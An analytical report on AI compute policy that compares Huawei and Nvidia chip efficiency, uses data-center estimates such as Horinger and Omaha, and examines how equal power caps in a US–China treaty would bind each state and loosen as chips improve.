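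Software can affect output more than the choice of chip does. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements of a GB300 NVL72, the successor to Nvidia's GB200 system, tested with each of two software packages. At the same speed for each user, one package produced 1,920 tokens a second per accelerator and the other 9,228. That 4.8-fold difference is about twice the rated efficiency gap between Nvidia and Huawei.

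Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's and expects Huawei's real performance to be lower than the rated figures suggest. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. They cite the software DeepSeek released for Ascend chips at the end of September 2026. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because DeepSeek can write excellent code for its own models while most other developers still struggle. Either way, China can gain compute by improving its software, without adding chips or using more power.

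Shan and Patel also tested an Ascend 950PR, one of Huawei's newer accelerators, and reported a power reading of 203 watts with no program running. At that rate, 100,000 idle chips would use about 20 MW. They also found that Huawei sells many versions of the same chip because only some of those it makes reach the intended speed and power. Huawei sorts the rest into lower grades with fewer working cores or less memory. An inspector who knew that a building contained Ascend 950s would therefore still not know exactly how much compute each watt delivered.

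### The Ascend 950 against Nvidia's GB300 and Vera Rubin

Both companies have introduced newer hardware since the CloudMatrix 384. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 has 72 B300 accelerators, and its successor, Vera Rubin, has 72 R200s. Huawei's current generation is the Ascend 950, which comes in a PR version for reading prompts and a DT version with faster memory. The table combines figures from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye, 2026) and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Tom's Hardware). Speeds are per accelerator.

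| Accelerator | 8-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | 4-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | about 5 | 13.5 | 8 | shipping |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | in production since early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 2 | 4 | due in the fourth quarter |
| Nvidia R200 | 17.5 | 35 | 19–22 | due in the second half of 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | 2 | 4 | 9.6 | roadmap, early 2027 |
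| Ascend 960PR | 2 | 8 | 2.4 | roadmap, third quarter of 2027 |

In dense 8-bit arithmetic, Huawei's Ascend 960DT would be about as fast as Nvidia's H200 of 2023, which still leaves Huawei more than three years behind. Tom's Hardware concludes that the 960DT will be only half as fast, because it lists the H200 at 4 PFLOP/s. That figure almost certainly includes the doubling that Nvidia claims when half the numbers are zeros, since the H200 has the same computing circuits as the H100, whose dense 8-bit speed is 2 PFLOP/s. A treaty that did not specify dense speeds could misjudge one side's hardware by a factor of two.

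It is less clear which of Huawei's larger systems are in use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports Huawei's claim that more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs, the machines behind the CloudMatrix 384, are in service. At full load, 1,000 complete systems would draw about 560 MW. The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. According to ServerNews, Huawei also told the press that this system is already in large-scale commercial use, but Epoch AI lists it for the fourth quarter of 2026, and another Russian report, *Huawei замахнулась на ИИ-кластеры в пять раз крупнее Colossus Илона Маска*, has deliveries starting no later than early 2027. The later dates are more believable for full-size systems, since the 950DT itself was due only in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to release the Atlas 960, with 15,488 chips, in late 2027.

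A B300 is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic and about five times as fast in 8-bit. Its advantage per watt is smaller because the Ascend chip uses less power, but without measured power for the new systems, any figure is a rough estimate. If each accelerator, with its share of the system, needs as much power as in the previous generation (1.46 kW for Huawei and 2.01 kW for Nvidia), Nvidia's advantage per watt would be about 4.9 times in 4-bit and 3.6 times in 8-bit. The GB300 probably uses more power than the GB200, which would lower both ratios, but the Atlas 950's larger network could need more switches and transceivers per chip, which would raise them.

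The 2.3 figure is for 16-bit work and the 3.6 figure is for 8-bit, so they do not show that the gap has widened. In FP8, Nvidia's advantage over the older 910C was 4.6. On these assumptions, the Ascend 950 narrows the 8-bit gap a little, mainly because it is Huawei's first chip in this line to support FP8.

Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. An R200's rated 4-bit speed is 35 PFLOP/s for training and, according to Tom's Hardware, 50 PFLOP/s for inference. These speeds are 2.6 and 3.7 times that of a B300. Unless a Rubin rack uses less power than a Blackwell rack, the rest of the claimed gain has to come from faster memory, better networking or a favorable choice of workload. A treaty should not treat the vendor's 5.4 figure, which applies to a particular kind of work, as a ratio of rated speeds.

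### Horinger and Omaha

Real data centers ought to provide a check on these specifications. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its data center directory, estimates that the campus had 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 on 237 MW for Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska. These estimates imply 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Horinger and 840 at Omaha, or 1.8 times as many.

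The ratio is lower than 2.3, but Omaha runs on several generations of TPUs, accelerators that Google designs for itself, so the comparison is not between Huawei and Nvidia. The directory lists when each building came into use, so one can calculate each building's yield separately.

| Building | In use from | H100-equivalents added | IT power added | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
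| Omaha 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 79 MW | 506 |
| Omaha 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 79 MW | 608 |
| Omaha 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 79 MW | 1,405 |
| Horinger 1 | June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW | 452 |
| Horinger 4 | May 2026 | 22,000 | 45 MW | 489 |
| Horinger 5 | August 2026 | 40,000 | 83 MW | 482 |

Google's first building is barely more efficient than Huawei's. Google's third, which opened within two months of Horinger 5, yields 2.9 times as much computing per megawatt. An average for a whole site or country would depend heavily on how old its chips are.

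These figures depend on the same kind of specifications they might seem to confirm, so they are not independent evidence. For Horinger, Cottier and Bye counted and measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove. That gave 286 MW of IT capacity for four buildings, three of which were running. To estimate the number of chips inside, they took Huawei's sales over time and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. The result was 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with each 910C counted as 0.76 of an H100.

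Nobody outside Huawei counted those chips. The estimate comes to 1.50 kW of IT power per accelerator, within about 3% of the 1.46 kW in the CloudMatrix 384's published specifications. Epoch AI's directory entry lists "chip efficiency" among the factors the estimate is based on. If Epoch AI calculated the number of chips by dividing the site's power by an assumed power per chip, then dividing the site's compute by its power mostly reproduces that assumption.

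A second Chinese site shows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 MW, all from Ascend 910Cs, and expects 388,000 on 700 MW in 2027. The yield is 557 per megawatt now and 554 after the expansion, as expected if Epoch AI calculated compute from power using a fixed efficiency. It is also 17% higher than at Horinger. Horinger's older 910Bs may explain some of the gap, but they are only 7% of its chips, so much of it probably comes from different assumptions.

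The yield per megawatt also depends on how many racks are occupied. The directory projects that the four buildings at Horinger will use 216 MW of IT power, while their cooling equipment suggests a capacity of 286 MW. The difference matches the district's reported rack occupancy of about 76%. Epoch AI expects all four buildings to be running by the end of 2026 with 104,000 H100-equivalents, which would be 481 per megawatt in use but only 364 per megawatt of capacity. Under a capacity limit, the empty racks would make Huawei's chips look less efficient than they are.

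Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW by early 2028, or only 274 H100-equivalents per megawatt, although it will contain the newer Ascend 950DT. Much of the apparent decline comes from how Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents. It rates most chips by their 8-bit speed relative to the H100's, which makes an Ascend 950 about half an H100. Because the 910C has no FP8, Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed, which gives it a score of 0.76. A treaty that used this conversion would count less compute against China for a 950 than for a 910C, although the 950 is about a third faster for a model that uses FP8.

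Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger's compute. If the 170 MW were exactly right, the yield would be between 212 and 829 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the upper end is almost the same as Omaha's average. Other evidence supports the power estimate better than the chip count. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared its result with a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators, but neither figure is evidence of which chips the building contains. The article also repeats the figure that Nvidia's latest chips are 2.5 times as efficient, which again comes from SemiAnalysis.

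An independent measurement would require counting the chips in a building and measuring the building's power draw while they did known work. Without the count, the range of possible computing capacity at a single site is very wide. The 170 MW at Horinger would support about 213,000 H100-equivalents if the racks contained GB200s instead of Ascends, and the cooling towers on the roof could look the same.

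## Whom equal power caps favor, and under what conditions

How much an equal power cap favors the state with the more efficient chips depends on whether both states have enough chips to use all the power the cap allows.

### The argument from efficiency

The argument that an equal cap favors the United States runs as follows:

1. Both states receive the same allowance of IT load.
2. Both use all of it.
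3. American data centers get more compute from each watt than Chinese ones.
4. The United States therefore has more compute.

Under an equal cap of 100 MW, China could run about 179 of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, with a combined rated speed of 54 EFLOP/s. (One EFLOP/s is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second.) The United States could run about 690 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with a combined rated speed of 124 EFLOP/s. China would need 231 MW to match that speed with CloudMatrix systems.

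The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the one about efficiency is fairly well supported, although American data centers do not all run GB200s. Epoch AI's figures for the largest sites imply 1,237 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power at Stargate Abilene, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, but only 789 at New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own Trainium chips. Huawei's Horinger campus has 476, so Abilene has 2.6 times as much compute per megawatt as Horinger, and New Carlisle has 1.7 times as much.

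The claim that both states would use all their power is much weaker.

### When a cap binds

A state cannot run chips it does not have. Its compute under a cap is therefore:

**compute = the smaller of (cap × compute per megawatt) and (rated compute of all available chips)**

A cap is binding when it holds a state below the compute it would otherwise run. This happens if all the state's chips together need more power than the cap allows, because some of them then have to stay off.

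About 687,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips use 1 GW of IT load. Patel and colleagues estimate that the silicon Huawei obtained from TSMC was enough for 1.05 million 910Cs over 2024 and 2025. Those chips would use about 1.5 GW, so a 5 GW cap would not limit China's compute if it had no others. But China also has older Huawei chips, chips from other Chinese companies and many imported chips, and Huawei has kept producing more.

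### How much power China's chips could use

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, draws on sales records, company reports and smuggling estimates. It estimates that there are about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, mostly from chips sold by the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies rent another million abroad.

The table converts those chip counts into power and adds Huawei's production for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million chips. It counts each Ascend 910C and each Huawei chip made in 2026 as 1.46 kW, which is a 910C's share of the power of a CloudMatrix system. For the other chips, IT power is the chip's rated power multiplied by 1.74, Epoch AI's factor for servers and networking in a GB200 system. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the rated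 power of the main models. The table uses 400 watts for Nvidia's H20 and a guess of 350 watts for chips from smaller Chinese designers.

| Chips in China | Number | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, through 2025 | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.95 GW | 527 |
| Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.42 GW | 484 |
| Other Chinese designs | 1.2 million | 203,000 | 0.73 GW | 279 |
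| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 | 1.04 GW | 215 |
| Other legal imports | 470,000 | 239,000 | 0.41 GW | 584 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 265,000 | 452,000 | 0.39 GW | 1,165 |
| Huawei production in 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 2.19 GW | 402 |
| **Total** | **6.2 million** | **2.7 million** | **6.1 GW** | **440** |

On these estimates, a cap binds China only if it is below about 6 GW of IT load.

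A Chinese government speech gives some outside support to ChinaTalk's estimate that China had 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The speech, which a reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed out, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million PFLOP/s at that date. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that is 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk also published an estimate based on what Chinese developers need for their models. It came to 2.8 million including rented chips, the same as the supply-based count, but its author concedes that it involved a lot of guesswork.

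Huawei's production is less certain. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire assumed one million chips in 2026 in his median case and two million in his high case. With his figures, China's threshold would be 5.4 or 6.8 GW. His high case now looks less extreme than he intended, because he called 800,000 chips in 2025 a very aggressive assumption and that number is now Epoch AI's estimate for the year.

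The threshold will rise as Huawei makes more chips. At the 2026 rate, Huawei alone would add about 2.2 GW a year, and a 10 GW cap would begin to bind China in a little under two years. But Huawei may not be able to keep up that rate, because it lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits next to the processor in most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use HBM made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

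Processor supply is a looser limit. According to SemiAnalysis, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced production lines for them. If Chinese memory makers caught up, the threshold could rise quickly.

### How much power American chips could use

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the five largest designers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW of facility power. It multiplies the chips' rated power, 12 GW, by 2.5 to cover everything else in a data center. Multiplying the 12 GW by the factor of 1.74 used above gives an IT load of about 21 GW.

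The United States probably has close to three-quarters of this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If the United States also has 72% of the power, its chips from before 2026 need about 15 GW. With 72% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, it has 14.4 million.

Nvidia's production in 2026 adds more compute than all those older chips. Epoch AI expects 5.9 million chips, with as much compute as 23 million H100s. If each chip needs 2.01 kW, as in a GB200 rack, and 72% of the chips stay in the United States, the American stock grows by 16.6 million H100-equivalents and needs another 8.5 GW. The American total would then be about 31 million H100-equivalents, using roughly 24 GW.

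This leaves out the large amount of compute that Google, Amazon and AMD added in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter alone. Huawei will make less than half that amount in the whole year.

Other errors may make the 30 GW estimate too high. It assumes that a data center draws 2.5 times the rated power of its chips, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says roughly twice, which would lower the world total to 24 GW. Some of the 2026 chips will also still be in warehouses or half-built data centers at the end of the year, in both countries. But the American threshold is so far above the Chinese one that none of these errors changes which state a cap of 10 GW would bind.

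### Three levels of equal cap

A government that had to switch off some of its chips would start with the least efficient ones. Under a low cap, the United States would keep Nvidia's newest chips running. China would keep its smuggled Nvidia chips, then the better legal imports, and use the rest of its power allowance for Ascend 910Cs. The table shows the rated compute each side would have left.

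| Equal cap on IT load | Which state it binds | United States (H100-equivalents) | China (H100-equivalents) | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | both | 3.9 million | 1.3 million | 2.9 times |
| 10 GW | United States only | 18 million | 2.7 million | 6.7 times |
| 30 GW | neither | 31 million | 2.7 million | 11 times |

The United States has more compute in every row, but its advantage is greatest where the cap has no effect. At 10 GW, it loses 13 million H100-equivalents and China loses none. At 2 GW, the United States loses 87% of its compute and China about half. The five largest American sites alone have 4.4 GW of IT power, so under a 2 GW cap the United States would have to shut down more than half of their equipment and all its other AI data centers.

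An equal power cap favors the United States at every level when compared with equal compute. But any equal power cap low enough to bind the United States favors China relative to having no treaty, because the United States has far more computing to lose.

The 2.9 in the first row is probably a little high, because Nvidia's 2026 chips are likely to need more power than the 2.01 kW of a GB200. If they need a quarter more, the United States would have 3.1 million H100-equivalents at 2 GW, and its advantage would fall to 2.3 times.

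### Nvidia chips in China

China has both Huawei and Nvidia chips, which the usual comparison of the two companies' systems leaves out. According to ChinaTalk's figures, Nvidia chips provided more of the compute inside China before 2026 than Huawei chips did, at about 890,000 H100-equivalents against 700,000.

But a fleet of Nvidia chips can also be inefficient. China's most common Nvidia chip is the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls by cutting its arithmetic speed to about 15% of an H100's. The H20 yields 215 H100-equivalents per megawatt, less than half as many as Huawei's Ascend 910C. A Chinese government that wanted to train models under a low cap would switch off its H20s before its Huawei chips. It might leave the H20s on to run finished models, because they have fast memory and ChinaTalk considers them arguably better than the H100 at that work.

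Smuggled chips are the efficient part of China's fleet, and they matter most when the cap is low. Under a 400 MW cap, China could fill almost its entire allowance with them, and the American advantage would be only about 1.7 times. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, and its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the true figure were 1.6 million, China would have about 2.0 million H100-equivalents under a 2 GW cap instead of 1.3 million, and the American advantage would shrink to 1.9 times.

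Legal imports could have a similar effect. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. McGuire considered a scenario in which China buys three million of them in 2026. They would more than double the compute inside China and use about 3.7 GW, so a cap would begin to bind China at about 10 GW instead of 6. But IFP, an American think tank, reports that Nvidia had made only about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped to wait for Beijing's approval. Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive said production would restart.

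Chinese companies may also divide work between chips in a way that national averages don't reflect. According to Blablová and Rahman, ByteDance and Tencent plan to run finished models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. If so, the training that matters most for a treaty would take place on China's most efficient hardware, and a calculation based on Huawei's chips would overstate the American advantage in training.

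### Chips outside the country

A cap on power used inside China would not cover the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk estimates that these amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. At the central estimate, they would raise the compute available to China under a 2 GW cap from 1.3 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents and reduce the American advantage to a factor of about 1.7.

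ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems a weak reason, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the foreign data center during a training run, and a developer in Beijing only needs to send the training data and collect the results. The more serious obstacle is probably that the rented chips may not be in large enough clusters.

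Epoch AI finds that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and some of it is outside the United States. A treaty that counted chips by owner would charge those foreign sites to the American allowance, even if their customers were Chinese. A rule based on who uses the chips would be closer to the treaty's purpose, but electricity meters don't identify users, so inspectors would need customer records from cloud companies in third countries.

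### Differences in software and utilization

All the figures so far are rated speeds, and the evidence on how much of its rated speed a Huawei chip achieves can be interpreted in two ways.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek found in tests that an Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. Blablová and Rahman take this to mean 60% of the H100's rated speed, which would be about 80% of the 910C's rating. But they also cite measurements in which the H100 reached 70–75% of its rated speed. If DeepSeek compared the two chips' actual speeds, as seems more likely, the 910C reached about 58% of its rating.

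The difference affects how much an equal power cap would favor Nvidia's chips. Suppose a GB200 achieves the same share of its rated speed as an H100. If the 910C reaches 80% of its rated speed, Nvidia's rated advantage of 2.3 times per watt falls to about 2.2. If it reaches 58%, the advantage rises to 2.9. A test on one chip is also weak evidence about training on tens of thousands. Blablová and Rahman note that the training runs Huawei itself had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand chips.

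Poor software would hardly affect whether the cap binds, since a chip waiting for data still draws power. But China would get less useful computing from its power allowance, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for compensation. An American negotiator could reply that China can fix its software by itself, and that permanent compensation would give it a lasting advantage once it had.

### Whether equal compute is the right standard

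Those who object that an equal cap is unfair to China assume that a fair treaty would give both states the same compute. With the present fleets, equal compute would require very unequal power caps. The United States would have to be capped at about 1.4 GW to bring it down to the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that China has now, while China could use 6.1 GW. The United States would give up 91% of its compute and China would give up none.

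Negotiators could instead require both states to make the same percentage cut, which would preserve the United States' 11-fold advantage in compute. An equal power cap of 2 GW would reduce that advantage to about threefold. Equal power caps are therefore a compromise, better for China than equal percentage cuts but worse for it than equal compute limits. They also make no allowance for population, although China has about four times as many people for its chips to serve.

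A government that considers advanced AI dangerous no matter who builds it might care less about the ratio between the two states' compute than about what each could still do. If both were capped at 2 GW and each used all of it for one training run at 40% utilization, the United States would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about a week and China in about three weeks. Two of the treaty drafts set their training limit at that level.

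## How a fixed megawatt cap loosens as chips improve

Both of those training times would shorten every year, even if neither state used another watt. Newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity, so a cap that stays at 2 GW permits more compute each year. If the performance per watt of a state's chips improves by a factor of g annually, its compute under a constant, binding cap after t years is:

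**C(t) = C(0) × g<sup>t</sup>**

C(0) is the compute the state ran when the treaty began. The formula assumes that PUE and utilization stay the same. With g = 1.4, compute doubles in about 2.1 years and grows 5.4-fold in five years, so the American run that takes a week today would then take less than a day and a half.

### How fast performance per watt improves

Scher and Thiergart use a rate of 1.6 and credit Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's published rate is lower. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, both give 40% a year, without a margin of error. But the newer page also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out to 29% a year. Its one worked comparison is closer to the slower rate. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 of 2020,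 a gain of 32% a year. An older Epoch AI study found a doubling time of three years, or 26% a year.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-documented estimate of how fast computing per watt improves. It covers 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they entered service between 2019 and early 2025, and divides each system's rated 16-bit speed by the peak power of its data center. The ratio rose by a factor of 1.34 a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43), and almost all of the gain came from new chips. Where owners had not published a system's power, the paper estimates it from the number and type of chips, so the trend partly reflects manufacturers' ratings. But the ratio uses the peak power of whole data centers, which is what a facility capacity limit would restrict.

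Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.6 is outside that interval. Pilz and colleagues and Epoch AI both find that speed per chip has grown at that rate, so Scher and Thiergart may have confused speed per chip with speed per watt. Speed per chip grows faster because newer chips also use more power. An H100 draws 700 watts, and current chips draw around 1,000.

| Yearly factor | Source | Doubling time | Growth in five years | Yearly cut in the cap that would hold compute constant |
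|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Pilz and colleagues, low end | 3.1 years | 3.1-fold | 20% |
| 1.34 | Pilz and colleagues, central | 2.4 years | 4.3-fold | 25% |
| 1.4 | Epoch AI | 2.1 years | 5.4-fold | 29% |
| 1.6 | Scher and Thiergart | 1.5 years | 10.5-fold | 37.5% |

A rate of 1.3 to 1.4 seems the best basis for planning, with 1.6 as a pessimistic case. Any of these averages could be badly wrong for a single year, because efficiency jumps when a new generation of chips arrives.

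Gains in chip efficiency may also not carry over fully to the facility. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, accelerators account for only about 40% of the power in AI data centers. If new chips do 40% more work per watt and the other equipment's power stays in proportion to the chips' power, the whole facility also does 40% more work per watt. If the other equipment instead needs as much power as before for each unit of compute, the facility gains only 13%. Where Pilz and colleagues had to estimate, they assumed a fixed ratio between chip power and total IT power, which corresponds to the larger gain.

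Changes in number format have the opposite effect, because developers who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit work gained more than the 16-bit trend shows. Epoch AI thinks most of this gain is over, because formats are already down to 8 or 4 bits. Useful output can still grow faster than rated speed for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year when rated compute grew 2.6-fold.

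### Why a fleet lags the newest chips

The trend describes leading hardware, but a state's data centers contain chips of several ages. Suppose a state replaces a quarter of its capacity each year and the newest chips improve by 40% a year. Chips that are one, two and three years old then have 71%, 51% and 36% of the newest chips' efficiency, and the fleet's average is 65%. Replacing the fleet over six years instead of four lowers the average to 51%, and replacing it over two years raises it to 86%.

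A steady lag behind the newest chips lowers the state's compute but doesn't slow its growth. A fleet on a four-year replacement cycle is always about 1.3 years behind, and it improves by the same 40% a year. If the state shortens its cycle from six years to two, it gets 1.7 times as much compute from the same megawatts, on top of the yearly improvement.

Without a cap, fast growth keeps the average age of a state's chips low. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If sales had always grown at that rate, the past year's chips would account for 60% of all the compute ever sold. Once a cap binds, a state can add new chips only by switching off old ones.

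The cap also gives operators a reason to replace chips early. Normally an operator keeps an old chip as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Under a binding cap, the old chip also uses power that a more efficient one could use. At Google's campus in Omaha, for example, the two buildings that opened in 2024 together hold 88,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects a fifth building, due in July 2028 with the same power as each of the others, to hold about 401,000. If Google refitted the two oldest buildings with the fifth building's chips, the site's compute would rise from 904,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.6 million without using any more power.

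Developers already move their most demanding work to new chips quickly. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Older chips remain in use for other work, but a cap would cause them to be retired sooner. If the cap were low, the United States would have enough new chips to replace old ones early. On the estimate above, the country adds 8.5 GW of Nvidia chips in 2026, enough to fill a 2 GW allowance four times over. The treaty would also have to deal with retired chips, because a state that stored them could reconnect them if it withdrew.

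### Running more chips at lower speed

A state can also get more compute from its power allowance by running its existing chips more slowly. A chip with a lower clock speed can run at a lower voltage. If an operator lowers the clock speed by 20% and the voltage by 10%, switching power falls to 65% (0.8 × 0.9², because switching power varies with the square of the voltage). The chip then does 80% of the work on 65% of the switching power, or 23% more work per watt. But memory and transistor leakage use power at any speed, so slowing the chip below a certain clock speed makes it less efficient.

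Measured gains are smaller than those in this example. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) describes tests of Nvidia's H100 and H200 with power limits between 200 and 700 watts. In large matrix multiplications, each 100-watt increase between 500 and 700 watts improved performance by only about 10%. A chip limited to 500 watts therefore does about 83% as much work as one at 700 watts, which is about 16% more work per watt. Seven chips at 500 watts use the same 3,500 watts as five at 700, so the operator needs 40% more chips to get 16% more compute from the same power.

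Most of the gain from running chips slower disappears if the meter covers the whole facility. On Scher and Thiergart's figures, each H100 needs another 500 watts for servers, networking and cooling. Limiting the chip to 500 watts reduces the total from 1,200 watts to 1,000, which is 17% less power for 17% less work. Cooling would need a little less power too, so a small gain remains. The gain would be much larger under a cap on accelerator power alone.

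An operator can slow a chip by setting a power limit and letting the chip adjust its own clock, as in those tests, or by fixing the clock directly. In a stress test on three generations of Nvidia chips, *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) found that fixing the clock gave higher peak efficiency. A careful operator could therefore probably achieve more than the 16%.

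The type of work matters even more. When a language model writes its answer, the chips mostly wait for memory, so a slower clock reduces output only slightly. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) reports no loss of output in this phase under a 400-watt limit. That limit may not have saved any power, however. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) points out that a power limit has no effect on a chip that was already drawing less than the limit. In that case, the operator would have to lower the clock itself to save power.

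Running chips more slowly gives a one-time gain, and it mainly helps a state with spare chips. Under a 10 GW cap, the United States would have about 14 GW of idle chips to spread the work over. China would have none, because its chips would need only about 6 GW. A capacity limit that counts each chip at its nominal power would prevent this.

### When the two sides improve at different rates

If both states' chips become more efficient at the same rate, an equal power cap allows each state more compute over time but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If American chips improve by 40% a year and Chinese chips by 20%, an American advantage of 2.3 times in compute per watt grows to 5.0 times after five years.

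Epoch AI's projections for Omaha and for Huawei's campus at Horinger suggest something like this:

| Date | Horinger (H100-equivalents per MW) | Omaha (H100-equivalents per MW) | Omaha's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2026 | 476 | 840 | 1.8 times |
| February 2028 | 402 | 1,592 | 4.0 times |
| July 2028 | 402 | 2,289 | 5.7 times |

Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 MW by February 2028, and Omaha to have 904,000 on 395 MW by July 2028. Omaha's advantage per megawatt would then rise from 4.0 to 5.7 times, but much of that increase comes from one new building at Omaha, so the ratio depends on the date chosen. Horinger's decline from 476 to about 402 H100-equivalents per megawatt is largely a result of how Epoch AI converts the Ascend 950. If Horinger stayed at 476, Omaha's advantage in July 2028 would still be 4.8 times. These forecasts rest on assumed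 chip efficiencies, and Google has not yet started two of the five buildings. They show a plausible direction, but a treaty should not treat them as measurements.

There are physical reasons to expect the gap to widen. American export controls keep advanced lithography machines from SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's until at least 2030. Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Transistor density will improve by only about 20% over that time, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

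Larger packages help Huawei much less under a power cap than under a limit on the number of chips. Two dies in one package do about twice the work of one, but they also use about twice the power. Shorter connections between the dies save some energy, and Huawei may improve its circuit design, but a fourfold gain per chip could still be a small gain per watt. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking shortens the wires and could improve efficiency, but Nvidia plans stacked chips on a much better process for 2028.

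Even a cap that binds only the United States would not stop its lead over China from growing. Under a 10 GW cap, the United States would begin with about 18 million H100-equivalents, and a 40% improvement in chip energy efficiency would add 7.2 million in the first year. China's whole stock is about 2.7 million, and Huawei's 2026 production adds less than a million.

### Ways to tighten the cap

A treaty could lower the cap on a schedule. If compute per watt grows by a factor of g each year, holding compute constant requires dividing the cap by g each year, a cut of 29% at g = 1.4 and 37.5% at g = 1.6. After five years, a 2 GW cap would fall to 372 MW at the lower rate and 191 MW at the higher one. Both are less than Google's Omaha campus is due to use in 2028.

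A schedule's main weakness is that the parties have to guess the rate of improvement in advance. If they assume that efficiency improves by 40% a year and it actually improves by 60%, compute nearly doubles in five years. If they use the central estimate of Pilz and colleagues, the 90% interval around it means that compute after five years could be anywhere from 29% lower to 38% higher than intended. A common schedule also suits two states poorly if their chips improve at different rates. Cuts of 29% a year would hold American compute constant if American chips improved by 40% a year, but China's compute would fall by 54% in five years if its chips improved by only 20% a year.

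Steep cuts create practical problems too. Operators would have to shut down halls with years of use left. Unless they also removed the transformers and cooling plant, a state could refill the halls after withdrawing from the treaty. Small hidden sites would also matter more. A site with 10 MW of IT load, near the limit of what satellites reliably detect, is 0.5% of a 2 GW allowance but 2.7% of a 372 MW one.

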